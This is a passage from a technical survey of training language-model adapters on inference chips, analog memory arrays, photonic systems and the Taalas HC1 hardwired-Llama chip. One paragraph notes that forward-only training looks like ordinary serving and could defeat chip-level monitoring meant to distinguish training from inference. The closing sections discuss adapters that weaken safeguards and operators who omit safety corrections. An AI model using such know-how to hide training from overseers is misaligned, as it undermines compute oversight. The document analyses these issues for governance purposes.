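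Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, dispute that explanation. They found that a small share of larger weight changes produced nearly all the improvement, and that the model lost little on other tasks with suitable training settings. They attribute the earlier result to overfitting to a small training set. Performance on HellaSwag kept falling after Countdown had levelled off, which is consistent with overfitting, and Abdi's evidence for forgetting comes from one model and one other task. For now, forgetting looks like a risk of training for too long on too little data, not a fixed property of the method.

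Ba and colleagues found that, with equal computation, GRPO improved a model's first answer more, while evolution strategies improved the chance that at least one of 16 or 32 answers was right. Training on school maths with GRPO lowered that chance in 15 of 18 comparisons with the untrained model. They also found that larger models need smaller populations, which would help most where each forward pass takes a lot of computation.

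### Very large populations

Qiu's method changes every weight in every copy, so each copy needs its own set of matrices, and a server can't batch different copies efficiently. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced EGGROLL, which solves this as Infer-ZO does, by using thin random matrices in place of full ones. EGGROLL usually gives each copy a change of rank 1. All the copies share the multiplication by W, and the server processes each copy's small change as it would a customer's adapter in a batch. EGGROLL reached up to 91% of the speed of plain inference, and every answer in a batch could test a different change.

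EGGROLL used its largest population, 1,048,576 copies on a single GPU, to train a very small language model from scratch with weights stored as 8-bit integers. Its fine-tuning runs used fewer copies. A 1.5-billion-weight model from RWKV-7, a family of recurrent models, reached 35% on Countdown with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO on the same GPU in the same time. A 14-billion-weight RWKV-7 model improved from 7% to 33% on AIME25, a hard maths competition, after 12 hours of EGGROLL on 32 GPUs. GRPO needed too much memory to train that model.

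The choice of a recurrent model helped EGGROLL, because such a model has no growing cache and so leaves memory for more copies. On one GPU, EGGROLL ran 1,024 answers in parallel and GRPO ran 64. Sarkar and colleagues report that EGGROLL performed about as well as GRPO on Qwen models, which use the more common transformer design.

One might expect rank-1 changes to be a poor substitute for full ones. For one common way of scoring the copies, Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated how much noise they add when the score changes in proportion to the weights. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, the noise is proportional to

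mn + 1 + 2(m + n + 1)/r

and the last term is the price of low rank. For m = n = 4,096 and r = 1, it adds 16,386 to about 16.8 million, or 0.098%. They also constructed a mathematical example in which rank-1 training moves away from the best solution, but it depends on changes so large that the score curves sharply across them. In their language model runs, raising the rank to 8 gave no reliable gain, while making the random changes four times larger cut the average reward by 70 to 100% on the smaller models.

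EGGROLL's released code tests each random change in both directions, as MeZO does. Kaya and Hashemi's version, LOO-ROLL, tests it in only one direction and compares the score with the average of the other copies. After about 29 hours with each method, a 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model scored 52.8% on a set of competition maths problems with LOO-ROLL and 44.7% with EGGROLL. The gain came from fitting in more updates, 523 on average instead of 200. When they used the saved compute to test more random changes per update instead, the results were about the same as EGGROLL's.

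### From GPUs to inference chips

All of these experiments ran on GPUs. The methods need only forward passes and adapters, so they should also work on chips built for inference, but nobody seems to have tested this, and several things could prevent it.

The chip's software must accept new adapters at every step. On Qwen3-14B with a frozen base, Infer-ZO moves 0.65 GB of adapter data per step, which is little for a GPU but would be slow on a system that loads adapters only occasionally. Cards that run models compiled for fixed-size inputs would also have to process padding, and would lose the optimization that halved Infer-ZO's time. Infer-ZO also needs the exact loss, but some inference systems return only the generated text. Evolution strategies can work from that text alone.

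Low precision may be less of a problem for these methods than for backpropagation. Li and Ding trained an adapter on a frozen Qwen3-8B in an 8-bit format and scored 78.4% on film reviews after 1,000 steps, compared with 78.0% in the 16-bit format.

A more basic limit of EGGROLL is that the chip must be able to rewrite its base weights. Each change has rank 1, but the update adds up thousands of them, and the sum of 8,192 different rank-1 matrices of size 4,096 by 4,096 generally has full rank, so it doesn't fit in a small adapter. If all the copies shared the same V, as Infer-ZO's steps do, the sum would keep a low rank however many copies there were. Li and Ding's formula covers this case, but their Countdown runs used full-size changes. For chips whose base weights can't change, the most useful test would be to train a population entirely within a small adapter.

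To an observer who sees only the hardware, this kind of training resembles ordinary serving. The chip runs forward passes with adapters, as it does for customers, and stores no activations for a backward pass. In evolution strategies, the machines exchange scores instead of gradients. This could complicate proposals to distinguish training from inference by monitoring chips. The serving engine's operator can see more, including adapters that change at every step and, in Infer-ZO, pairs of requests with identical text.

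## Analog memory chips with frozen weights and small trainable adapters

Infer-ZO leaves the base model unchanged to save time. The case for doing so is stronger on chips that compute inside their memory, because every rewrite is slow and wears the hardware a little. LoRA therefore suits these chips well, but nearly all the evidence about fine-tuning on them comes from simulations.

### Multiplying with currents

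A digital processor fetches weights from memory and sends them to a separate multiplier. In an analog array, the memory itself does the multiplying. The array is a grid of wires with a tiny device at each crossing, and each device's conductance (how easily current flows through it) represents one weight. To multiply, the chip applies a voltage to each input wire in proportion to one input number. By Ohm's law, the current through a device is the voltage times the conductance. All the devices along an output wire feed their currents into it, and the currents add up:

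I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + … + GₙVₙ

Conductances of 20 and 5 microsiemens and voltages of 0.2 and 0.1 volts give currents of 4 and 0.5 microamperes. The output wire carries their sum, 4.5 microamperes, which is one number in the layer's output.

Conductances can't be negative, so chips store each weight as the difference between two devices. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for RRAM-based In-Memory Computing using DoRA*, write the weight as

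w = (G⁺ − G⁻) × w_max/G_max

If the largest weight is 1 and the largest conductance is 25 microsiemens, a weight of −0.6 takes conductances of 0 and 15.

All the memory devices in an array work at once. Li and colleagues at King's College London and IBM, whose design keeps the adapters on digital processors beside the arrays, assume tiles of 512 by 512 cells. Reading a tile once takes 128 to 512 nanoseconds and performs 262,144 multiply-adds, none of which are floating-point operations of the kind that compute laws count. In this design, 8-bit converters at the edges of each tile turn digital inputs into voltages and output currents back into numbers. A layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs 64 tiles, and an 8-billion-weight model needs about 30,000.

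Working chips are much smaller. According to *Current Opinions on Memristor-Accelerated Machine Learning Hardware* (2025), researchers demonstrated a 12 by 12 array in 2015. By 2019 the University of Michigan had a 54 by 128 array with its converters and a control processor on the same chip.

### Slow writes, noise and drift

Phase-change memory stores a weight in a material that conducts well when crystalline and poorly when glassy. Heat pulses set the proportion of each state, which the device retains without power. Resistive memory (RRAM) changes its conductance under an electric field. Both can hold a trained model for a long time, but writing weights to them accurately is hard.

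A chip usually has to write an RRAM cell, read it back and try again if the value is wrong. Dong and colleagues put this at about 100 nanoseconds per cell. For ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25.6 million weights, updating every weight once takes 2.56 seconds if the chip writes one cell at a time. At that rate, updating every weight of a 3-billion-weight model at each of the 1,215 steps in Geyko's phone run would take more than four days of writing. A chip could write to many tiles in parallel, but inference chips don't need the circuits for that.

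For occasional updates to weights stored in RRAM, the main obstacle is the time that writing takes, rather than wear. RRAM cells last for about 100 million writes, and Dong and colleagues count 2,400 updates in one conventional recalibration, so a chip could be recalibrated about 41,667 times, or once a day for 114 years. Frequent fine-tuning runs of many thousands of steps would wear out the cells sooner.

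The stored values are also inexact. A device's conductance ends up near its target, varies slightly between readings, and drifts over time. Dong and colleagues cite a drift of generally less than 20% of the target value for existing RRAM. In their simulations, a 20% drift reduced the accuracy of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, from 65.6% to 45.05%. Phase-change devices drift for years, so a model can gradually get worse after installation with no change to its software.

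### Training an adapter against simulated noise

Engineers can prepare a model for such a chip by adding noise during training, so that the model learns to tolerate it. The usual method retrains every weight for each task, so the chip must be reprogrammed or replaced when the task changes. Li and colleagues call their alternative AHWA-LoRA, where AHWA stands for "analog hardware-aware".

The chip keeps the pretrained weights as they are, and a GPU trains the adapter in a simulation of the chip. For every batch, the simulator draws a fresh random error for each frozen weight:

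W̃ = W + ΔW

Y = XW̃ᵀ + s(XAᵀ)Bᵀ

The errors in ΔW average zero and have a relative size of 6.7%, and the simulator adds 4% noise at the output converters. Gradients pass back through the noisy weights, but only A and B change.

This training runs entirely on a GPU. Li and colleagues use "on-chip adaptation" to mean only loading a new adapter without reprogramming the arrays. They suggest refreshing the adapter off the chip and reloading it when drift gets worse.

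Because the errors change with every batch, the adapter can only make the model less sensitive to errors of that size, not cancel them individually. It learns the task from the same data at the same time. In tests on MobileBERT, an older language model with 25 million weights, the F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answers) after ten simulated years was 74.97 with 2% training noise and 85.76 with 6.7%. At 12% noise, training collapsed.

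Only the noise statistics in this work come from real hardware. The simulator, IBM's AIHWKit, models phase-change devices using measurements from a chip with a million of them. Training replaces that detailed model with the simpler 6.7% figure, which was chosen because it worked well.

### Results on small and large models

The main test was SQuAD, in which the model answers a question by finding the answer in a passage. MobileBERT's adapters had rank 8 and 1.63 million parameters, about 6.6% of the model. After ten simulated years, AHWA-LoRA scored 85.36, while retraining all the weights scored 85.14. Without analog hardware, the two methods scored 89.17 and 90.01, respectively.

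It is safer to conclude that LoRA matched full retraining after ten years than that it did better. Its lead was only 0.22, and the supplementary tables from Li and colleagues list the recommended settings twice, with the same training loss but ten-year scores of 85.36 and 85.76, a larger difference than the lead. Li and colleagues attribute the lead to LoRA's smaller departure from the pretrained weights, but a lead this small doesn't need an explanation.

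The adapter also reduced GPU memory use during training by only 13%, from 37.72 to 32.92 GB, and memory use hardly changed between rank 1 and rank 16. As on phones, the activations take up most of the memory, and here the simulated hardware adds to them.

A single set of analog weights served eight language tasks, each with its own adapter. This took 38.1 million parameters in total, compared with 168 million for eight separately trained models. The analog model's average score was 78.8 at the start, the same as for the digital models, and 76.9 after ten years. But on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 52.9%, barely better than guessing. On QQP, which tests whether two questions mean the same thing, the digital model scored only 70.2%, 17 points below the analog one. That digital score looks too low, and a normal one would have put the digital average ahead.

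For Llama 3.1 8B, Li and colleagues used rank-16 adapters, which make up 0.52% of the model's weights, and trained them to follow instructions. Accuracy is in percent:

| Benchmark | Digital model | Analog, before the adapter | Analog, with the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 78.91 | 29.48 | 67.71 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 82.11 | 48.35 | 69.36 |
| ARC-easy (school science) | 81.10 | 29.42 | 54.71 |
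| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 73.88 | 51.78 | 55.80 |

Without the adapter, the noisy model does little better than guessing. The adapter recovers much of the loss on HellaSwag but very little on WinoGrande, where a guess is right half the time. These figures assume the full 6.7% noise. The HellaSwag score rises to 75.34% with 4% noise, and to 76.21% with the detailed phase-change model and no drift. The simulation left out the converters, and no score for this language model includes years of drift.

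Reinforcement learning was harder. Li and colleagues used GRPO with 16 answers to each maths question. At 6.7% noise, nearly all the answers were equally bad, so there were no better ones to reinforce, and they reduced the training noise to 3%. Accuracy on GSM8K then rose from 37.98% to 70.74%, compared with a rise from 67.63% to 85.06% for the digital model. The lower noise was only a simulator setting, which would not reduce the noise in real devices. Li and colleagues suggest first training on ordinary supervised examples at full noise, but they haven't tested this.

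Training an adapter on task data may also improve the score for reasons unrelated to noise. *FCDC* (2026), a study of attention computed with ferroelectric capacitors, controls for this by also training the same adapter on a clean model. With this control, noise raised the perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, by 2.8%, or by 0.8% if the adapter had trained with noise. On the smaller TinyLlama, training with noise cut the increase from 6.5% to 2.9%. Li and colleagues provide such a control for the maths task but not for the instruction tests, so part of the recovery in the table may come from ordinary fine-tuning.

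### Keeping the digital processor busy but not late

The analog tile's speed is wasted if it has to wait for the digital adapter. Li and colleagues pair each tile with a small cluster of eight general-purpose cores and a matrix accelerator. While the tile processes one group of tokens, the cluster adds the adapter's contribution to the previous group. If the tile and the cluster take about equally long, the adapter adds only about 4% to the time per layer. This figure also comes from a simulation, with tile speeds taken from published chips.

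The balance between the analog tiles and the digital cluster depends on tile speed. For a 512 by 128 matrix, the cluster takes 0.7 times as long as a tile that needs 512 nanoseconds per reading, but 2.57 times as long as one that needs 128, so the digital adapter becomes the bottleneck with faster tiles. The groups of 8 to 128 tokens suit MobileBERT, which processes a whole passage at once. A chatbot produces its answer one token at a time, so the pipeline would have less to overlap during generation.

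### Whether the array can help with training

To train an adapter on the chip, the frozen arrays have to compute dY W as well as XWᵀ. An analog array can compute both with the same devices, without a second copy of the weights or a new kernel. For dY W, the chip applies voltages to the output wires and reads currents on the input wires. On a phone, Zheng and colleagues needed operand exchange to avoid a second copy and a new kernel.

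Sending gradients back through the array requires converters on both sides of it, which a chip built only for inference would not otherwise need. Noise also distorts the activations in the forward pass and the gradients in the backward pass, and the adapter's update depends on both.

In April 2025, Dong and colleagues published a method that corrects drift in RRAM without a backward pass through the network. It trains adapters kept in SRAM, the ordinary fast memory of digital chips, using a copy of the model from before the drift as a teacher. For each layer in turn, the chip compares the output with the teacher's output for the same data and adjusts only that layer's adapter until the difference is small. No gradient has to travel between layers, so the chip never needs dY W.

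In the simulated tests on ResNet-20, the method used ten example images to raise accuracy from 45.05% to 63.55%, close to the original 65.6%. Ordinary backpropagation with ten images reached only 47.10%. On ResNet-50, the method reached 69.53%, compared with 65.79% for backpropagation and 75.73% before the drift. The 69.53% is the final accuracy, although Dong and colleagues describe it as if it were the share of accuracy recovered.

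They also claim that calibration becomes 1,250 times faster, because it makes 8% as many updates and each SRAM write takes a hundredth of the time. This compares only write time and leaves out the forward passes, which would take up most of the remaining time once writes are that fast.

Plain LoRA did badly in this setting. At rank 8 it reached only 52.11% on ResNet-20, while DoRA, a variant of LoRA, reached 61.39% at rank 1. DoRA adds a trained factor for each output of a layer, collected in a vector M:

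Y = M ∘ (XWᵀ + (XAᵀ)Bᵀ)

The circle means that each output is multiplied by its own factor. Dong and colleagues attribute the advantage to separating size and direction, which LoRA has to adjust with the same two matrices.

LoRA's failure here seems to conflict with the MobileBERT results, which led Li and colleagues to suggest that adapting to hardware may be a low-rank problem. Random errors in separate devices don't form a low-rank pattern. For a 512 by 512 matrix of independent errors, the best rank-8 correction removes only about 6% of their squared size. An adapter trained on the final answer doesn't have to cancel the errors, because it only has to preserve what the task depends on. Copying the teacher's output at every layer is a stricter goal, which could explain why DoRA's extra factors made such a difference.

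Calibration is also narrower than fine-tuning, because it can restore what the teacher could already do but can't teach a new task, which has no teacher. Its advantage is that it corrects the errors of one particular chip, whereas AHWA-LoRA prepares an adapter for typical errors. *VeRA+* (2026) aims at the same kind of drift correction with fewer extra parameters than LoRA, and reports tests on real RRAM devices.

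### Storing the adapter in analog devices too

The digital adapter limits the speed of Li and Ferro's design, so *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) puts the adapter on analog arrays too. It simulates the whole training run, including noisy products in the forward and backward passes. The simulation shows two problems that a digital adapter doesn't have, one in the inputs and one in the writes.

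The input problem comes from outliers. Before converting a row of inputs to voltages, the chip divides them by the largest value so that they all fit the converter's range. Language models have a few channels that regularly carry very large values. Suppose one channel holds 50 and the others about 1. A 7-bit converter, as modeled here, has a rounding error of up to 1/126 of the largest value, or 0.4, which is 40% of a typical input. The same happens to dY in the backward pass.

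Li, Wu and Chen's remedy, input reshaping, treats the two kinds of weights differently. For the frozen matrix, it uses the identity

Wx = (WD)(D⁻¹x)

D is a diagonal matrix with one scale for each channel. A short calibration run before training measures how large each channel usually gets, and the scale is that size to the power 0.8. Dividing the input of 50 by its scale shrinks it to about 2.2 and reduces the rounding error to less than 0.02. Multiplying the matching weights by the same scale, about 23, keeps the exact product the same. This works because W is frozen, so the chip has to write WD only once.

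The adapter's weights keep changing, so Li, Wu and Chen handle them differently, sending the eight worst channels through a separate "protected" path and the rest through the normal one. They assume that the protected path has no input errors but don't say what it would take to build. Most of the benefit doesn't depend on this path. In one test with Llama-3-8B, rescaling the frozen weights alone raised the F1 score from 24.49 to 42.01, and the protected path added another 1.5 points.

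The second problem is that an analog device can hold only a limited number of distinct levels. The main experiments use 100 levels, each 0.02 wide in the smaller Llama model. Training starts with a learning rate of 0.0001, and an AdamW step changes a weight by about that much, or 1/200 of a level. If the chip rounds each update to whole levels, the updates round to zero and the weights never change.

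Update accumulation solves this with a digital counter R for each adapter weight. At each step, the chip adds the new update to R. When R reaches a whole level, the chip sends one programming pulse to the device and subtracts the level from R. With constant updates of 0.0001, a weight would move one level every 200 steps, which is at most ten pulses over a 2,000-step run. In practice there are fewer because the learning rate decays.

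The table shows the F1 scores for Llama-3-8B on 512 general-knowledge questions, trained with AdamW.

| Simulated hardware | Accumulation only | Accumulation and reshaping | Reshaping only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect inputs, 100 levels | 48.5 | 48.4 | 35.5 |
| Noisy inputs, 100 levels | 31.5 | 43.9 | 30.3 |
| Noisy inputs, 20 levels | 26.9 | 39.4 | 30.3 |

The models scored in the last column for 100 levels probably never trained. With perfect inputs, AdamW and another optimizer, Muon, both ended on exactly 35.51, as they would if neither had changed the adapter. On a 1-billion-weight Llama model with noisy inputs, training without accumulation ended at about 9, the model's score before any adaptation. The analog adapter therefore needs accumulation to train at all.

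Reshaping also helps when used only during evaluation. On the smaller model, this raised the score from 18.20 to 22.02, and using it during training as well brought the score to 23.57. Most of the gain therefore comes from more accurate inference.

Having few levels raises the loss more than noisy inputs do. With perfect inputs and the Muon optimizer, the loss on new text for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, was 0.682 with a digital adapter, 0.712 with 100 levels and 0.790 with 20. Training with 20 levels works, but the result is clearly worse. Reducing the inputs to 4 bits and adding 2% noise raised the 100-level loss only to 0.736, and reshaping lowered it to 0.721.

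These simulations put only part of each model on analog arrays: the attention matrices in the first 6 of 32 blocks for Llama-3-8B, and those in all 16 blocks for the smaller Llama model. The smaller model's best score fell from about 30 with perfect inputs to 25 with noisy ones. Li, Wu and Chen report no tests of drift and name energy, speed and programming overhead as open questions.

Training an adapter stored in analog devices still requires digital memory. Each adapter weight needs its counter R and the optimizer's two running averages, all in digital form. The system needs less digital hardware only after training, when the model runs without a digital processor for the adapter.

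### Training adapters with light

Some designs multiply with light instead of electric current. Like analog memory chips, they suit LoRA because they multiply by large frozen matrices efficiently but their weights are awkward to change. No one seems to have trained an adapter on physical photonic hardware yet, but two groups simulated it in 2026.

*Opto-ViT-v2* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses microrings, tiny loops of silicon that pass more or less light depending on their temperature. The rings multiply by the frozen weights of an image classifier with 86 million weights, and electronics handle the adapter. For the backward pass, the chip loads the transposed weights into the same rings.

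All the layers share the adapter's two outer matrices, and each layer has its own 4 by 4 core between them. This leaves 8,448 numbers to train, apart from the final layer that chooses a label. To compute a core's gradient, the chip only has to store the layer's inputs after the first outer matrix has reduced each row to 4 numbers. Storing those instead of the full inputs cuts the memory for activations from 42 MB to 220 KB. The gradients of the shared matrices still require the full inputs, which the chip recomputes during the backward pass.

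Chen, Zhou and colleagues simulated the training in software, using noise calibrated on measurements of more than 200 real rings. Accuracy was within 0.3 to 0.8% of the noise-free result. When they tripled the variation between rings, accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, fell from 67.0% to 58.1%.

*LIELLA* (Huang, Ren et al., 2026) removes the base model from the user's device. A server sends the frozen weights to many users in a single stream of light pulses through optical fibre. Each user's device modulates the light with its own inputs, and detectors add up the result. An earlier system, Netcast, did this for inference over 86 kilometres of real fibre. *LIELLA* adds private adapters on the receiving side, with as few as 9,856 trained parameters for TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights.

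In their simulations, with 640 attojoules of light per multiply-add, backpropagation scored about 91% on classifying film reviews. Forward-only training scored 65 to 74% with the same receiver design, depending on the method, and needed at least eight times as much light to come within about two points of its own noise-free score. The receiver's noise easily hides the small loss differences that forward-only training relies on. As with the phase-change chips, adapters had to be trained with the noise present in use. At 160 attojoules, an adapter trained with noise scored 86.6%, and one trained without it scored 58.4%.

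Unlike a single chip, the user's device doesn't hold the weights, so it can't reverse the multiplication by itself. Backpropagation therefore needs a second stream with the transposed weights. A server operator who sends only the forward stream blocks backpropagation but not forward-only training, which uses the same stream as inference.

### Training on physical devices

Existing hardware experiments train small networks from scratch instead of adapting a large model. *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability* (2026) reports training on arrays of up to 8,064 memristors, which are devices, such as RRAM, whose conductance changes with use. Each layer learned from its own outputs, so no gradient had to pass back through the array. The programming pulses stayed below 1 volt, and accuracy held for about a month. An earlier experiment that ran a backward pass in hardware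 used a network of six devices.

A rank-8 adapter for a single 512 by 512 tile has 8,192 numbers and would need 16,384 devices, two per number. The largest of these arrays could hold about half of that adapter. MobileBERT's adapters have about 200 times as many numbers as the single-tile adapter. The table separates each study's hardware measurements from its simulations.

| Study | Where the adapter is | Where training ran | Hardware data |
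|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Ferro and colleagues | Digital processor beside each tile | GPU, simulated chip | Noise statistics from a million-device chip |
| Dong and colleagues | SRAM | Simulation | Drift size from published measurements |
| Li, Wu and Chen | Analog arrays | Simulation | None of their own |
| Chen, Zhou and colleagues | Electronics beside the optical cores | Simulation | Noise from more than 200 microrings |
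| Huang and colleagues | User's receiver | Simulation | Published component figures |
| Memristor arrays (2026) | No adapter | Physical devices | Training results and a month of stability |

The most practical next experiment would keep the adapter digital. Li, Ferro and colleagues consider MobileBERT small enough for current analog chips, and its adapters would fit in a few megabytes of ordinary memory. A chip with converters on both sides of its arrays could compute the forward and backward products with the frozen weights on real phase-change devices, while a processor beside it updated the adapter. That would test whether training still works with the devices' own noise, and how much time and energy the chip saves. Chips with weights fixed at manufacture don't drift as phase-change devices do, but their base model can never be reprogrammed.

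## Taalas HC1: a model fixed in silicon that still accepts adapters

Analog arrays are slow to rewrite, but the base weights in the HC1 can't be rewritten at all. The Toronto start-up Taalas announced this server chip in February 2026. Taalas built Llama 3.1 8B, a language model Meta released in mid-2024, into the chip's circuits at manufacture, so the HC1 can't run any other model. But it also has some ordinary rewritable memory, and Taalas uses part of that for LoRA adapters.

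### Weights in the wiring

Taalas keeps the details of its design secret, but its managers outlined it in an interview for The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026). The weights are in mask ROM, a read-only memory whose contents the factory sets when it prints the chip. According to Ljubisa Bajic, the chief executive, one transistor stores four bits and does the multiplication for them. The circuit is fully digital, so it has none of the noise and drift of analog arrays. Rewritable SRAM beside the ROM holds any adapters and the cache of results for earlier tokens.

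The design is fast because the weights never move. An ordinary chip has to read all the weights from memory for each new token. For a model with 8 billion 4-bit weights, it would have to read 68 terabytes per second to generate 17,000 tokens per second for one user. The memory of Microsoft's Maia 200, a recent AI chip, delivers 7 terabytes per second, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*.

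Taalas says the HC1 has an area of 815 square millimetres, close to the largest a factory can print in one piece, and 53 billion transistors made in TSMC's 6-nanometre process. Bajic told The Next Platform that a card uses about 200 watts and a ten-card server 2,500 watts. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* gives 250 watts per card, which is probably the server's total divided by ten.

The figure of 17,000 tokens per second also comes from Taalas. The table shows it beside the figures heise online lists for other chips running the same model.

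| Chip | Tokens per second for one user | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Taalas HC1 | about 17,000 | Taalas |
| Cerebras | 1,936 | Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm |
| SambaNova | 916 | Artificial Analysis |
| Groq | 609 | Artificial Analysis |
| Nvidia H200 | about 230 | Nvidia |

These are speeds for a single user. A GPU serves many users at once, so its total output is much higher than the table shows. When heise online tried the public chatbot that runs on the HC1, it reached almost 16,000 tokens per second. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* reports 15,000 to 16,000 for typical questions, as displayed by the chatbot. Both trials roughly support the claim, but neither is independent benchmarking, and heise online found no independent benchmarks at the time.

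### What an adapter can change

The HC1 applies an adapter with the same formula as any other chip, Y = XWᵀ + s(XAᵀ)Bᵀ. The ROM supplies the first term. The SRAM holds A and B, and changing them changes the second term. The layer behaves as if its weights were W + sBA, although W never changes.

If A and B had a rank of 4,096, their product could cancel a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W and put any other matrix of that size in its place. But A and B would then hold twice as many numbers as W, and the ROM would serve no purpose. At a practical rank such as 16, an adapter can adjust the layer's response to only 16 combinations of its inputs. That is often enough to teach a style or a narrow task, as the phone experiments showed.

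The HC1 can't merge a finished adapter into its weights, so it has to compute the adapter's term for every token. This adds little arithmetic, because a rank-16 adapter on all the main matrices of Llama 3.1 8B has about 42 million numbers, or 0.52% of the model. However, the chip has to read all of them 17,000 times per second to keep up with the ROM. With 16-bit numbers, that is 1.4 terabytes per second, so the adapter needs to be in memory on the chip. Taalas hasn't published how much an adapter slows the HC1 down.

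An adapter can be permanently merged into the model's weights only when the chip is manufactured. Taalas keeps most of the design the same for every model. Bajic told Reuters reporter Cherney that a chip has roughly 100 layers and that Taalas customizes two of the metal ones, after which TSMC needs about two months to finish it. A customer could therefore merge a proven adapter into the original weights and order new chips, but it would have to replace its hardware to install the update.

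### How much adapter fits

Taalas hasn't published the size of the SRAM, but the transistor count limits it. If each of the 8 billion weights takes at least one transistor, at most 45 billion remain. An ordinary SRAM cell uses six transistors per bit, so the chip could hold no more than about 0.94 GB even if all the remaining transistors were SRAM. The real figure must be well below that, because the chip also needs transistors for addition, attention and control.

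The adapter shares this space with the context cache. Llama 3.1 8B caches 65,536 numbers for each token of context. An adapter on all the main matrices has 2.62 million numbers per unit of rank, the same as 40 tokens of context. At equal precision, a rank-16 adapter uses the space of 640 tokens and a rank-64 adapter the space of 2,560. Even with no adapter, 0.94 GB would hold only about 7,000 tokens at 16 bits, although Meta designed the model for 128,000. Taalas lets customers configure the context length, which may be partly a way to divide the space between the cache and the adapter.

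The Kaitchup, a newsletter whose author worked for Taalas as a contractor on quantization and fine-tuning, says the chip can take "large adapters" but gives no rank. The larger the adapters, the fewer the card can hold at once. A rank-16 adapter takes 84 MB at 16 bits, so fewer than a dozen would fit in even the 0.94 GB. A company with thousands of customers, each with an adapter, would have to keep most of the adapters in the server's main memory and load them on demand.

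### A coarse base model

The weights in the ROM are less precise than those in any of the adapter experiments on phones. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Taalas's announcement of the chip, Bajic writes that they are a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers and concedes some loss of quality compared with GPUs. The Kaitchup's author says more strongly that the compression "clearly impacts model quality", but expects later chips to do much better.

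An adapter can't simply undo this damage, just as it couldn't cancel the random errors of analog devices. For independent errors in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the best possible rank-16 correction removes only about 1.6% of their squared size. The adapter has to help the model do its task despite the remaining errors.

Training an adapter is easier for the HC1 than for analog hardware, because every HC1 has exactly the same weights for as long as it works. An engineer who has those weights can load them on a GPU, train an adapter against the real errors, and use it on every card. An engineer who trains on Meta's published 16-bit weights instead would fit the adapter to a slightly different model. Bajic doesn't say which version customers should use.

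Neither Taalas nor The Kaitchup appears to have published an accuracy figure for any adapter on the HC1. Evidence from other systems is mixed. Dettmers and colleagues trained successfully at 4 bits on close relatives of Llama 3.1, while Zheng and colleagues saw a failure at 4 bits on a recurrent model, which Llama 3.1 isn't. Neither group went down to 3 bits. A useful test would score the HC1 and a GPU running the 16-bit model, each with and without the same adapter. Comparing the adapter's gain on each would show how much of its benefit the compression removes.

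### Where the training happens

Taalas promises "support for fine-tuning" through LoRA in its announcement, but everything it has described concerns running a finished adapter, and the training almost certainly takes place on GPUs. Backpropagation on the chip would need the product dY W, which requires sending gradients backward through the ROM, and Taalas has described no circuit for this. Zheng and colleagues could add the missing operation in software on Qualcomm's phone chips, but Taalas gained its speed by removing almost all programmability.

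A forward-only method like Infer-ZO, in which every trial is an adapter, could in principle run on the HC1. This is an inference from the chip's design, and nobody seems to have tried it. The card would have to accept new adapters at every step and return either the loss or the generated text. Its speed would help. Li and Ding's Countdown experiment with evolution strategies produced at most about 3.1 billion tokens, which one HC1 would generate in about 50 hours at 17,000 tokens per second. At The Kaitchup's figure of $0.0075 per million tokens, that would cost about $23.

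That calculation covers only the volume of text. Li and Ding's run changed whole weight matrices, which can't be changed on the HC1, and a version that trained only adapters might need more trials or learn less. Forward-only training would also still be weak on harder tasks. But if the adapter version worked, a customer of a hosted service could train a model on a chip with fixed weights just by uploading adapters and reading the answers.

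### Corrections and harmful changes

Suppose thousands of HC1 cards are already in use when researchers find a way to make Llama 3.1 8B give dangerous answers. An operator running the model on GPUs can replace the weights with a corrected version the same day. An HC1 operator can put a software filter around the model, but can change the model's own behaviour only by loading an adapter or by ordering new chips and swapping the cards.

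The adapter is a weaker repair than new weights. SRAM loses its contents when the power goes off, so the server has to reload the correction each time the card starts, and the card runs without it. Anyone who controls the server can leave it out and get back the original model with its flaw. The correction also uses memory that the context and customers' own adapters need. Adapters can be added together, so a card could apply both a correction and a customer's adapter if there were room. But if the customer trained on the uncorrected model, the combination might behave in a way that neither party tested.

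A harmful adapter would use the same memory. An adapter that weakens the model's safeguards has two thin matrices per layer, as does one that strengthens them, and the chip multiplies by the matrices in the same way in either case. File size doesn't indicate an adapter's purpose, and only tests of the model's behaviour with the adapter loaded could tell the two apart.

One advantage of fixed weights for a defender is that no adapter can damage the base model, so clearing the SRAM always restores the chip's factory behaviour. On a GPU server, an intruder could alter a few of the stored weights, and the operator would have to check gigabytes of data to find out. On an HC1, only the adapter and the text sent to the model can change what the model does, and the operator can compare the adapter, a file of some tens of megabytes, with an approved copy.

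A manufacturer could build cards that accept only adapters with its digital signature. That would stop unapproved changes, but it would also give the manufacturer a veto over every customer's fine-tuning. Bajic describes no such check. For now, Taalas can decide which adapters to load because it offers the chip through its own chatbot and online service. Buyers would take over that control if Taalas sold the cards in the numbers The Next Platform imagines, a few hundred thousand to a few million for one customer.

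### The sale to AMD

Taalas's founders previously worked at Tenstorrent, another AI chip company that Bajic founded. They developed the HC1 with 24 people and about $30 million. Outlook Business' *AMD To Acquire Chip Startup Taalas To Boost AI Inference Capabilities* reports that the company has raised around $219 million in total, including $169 million in February 2026.

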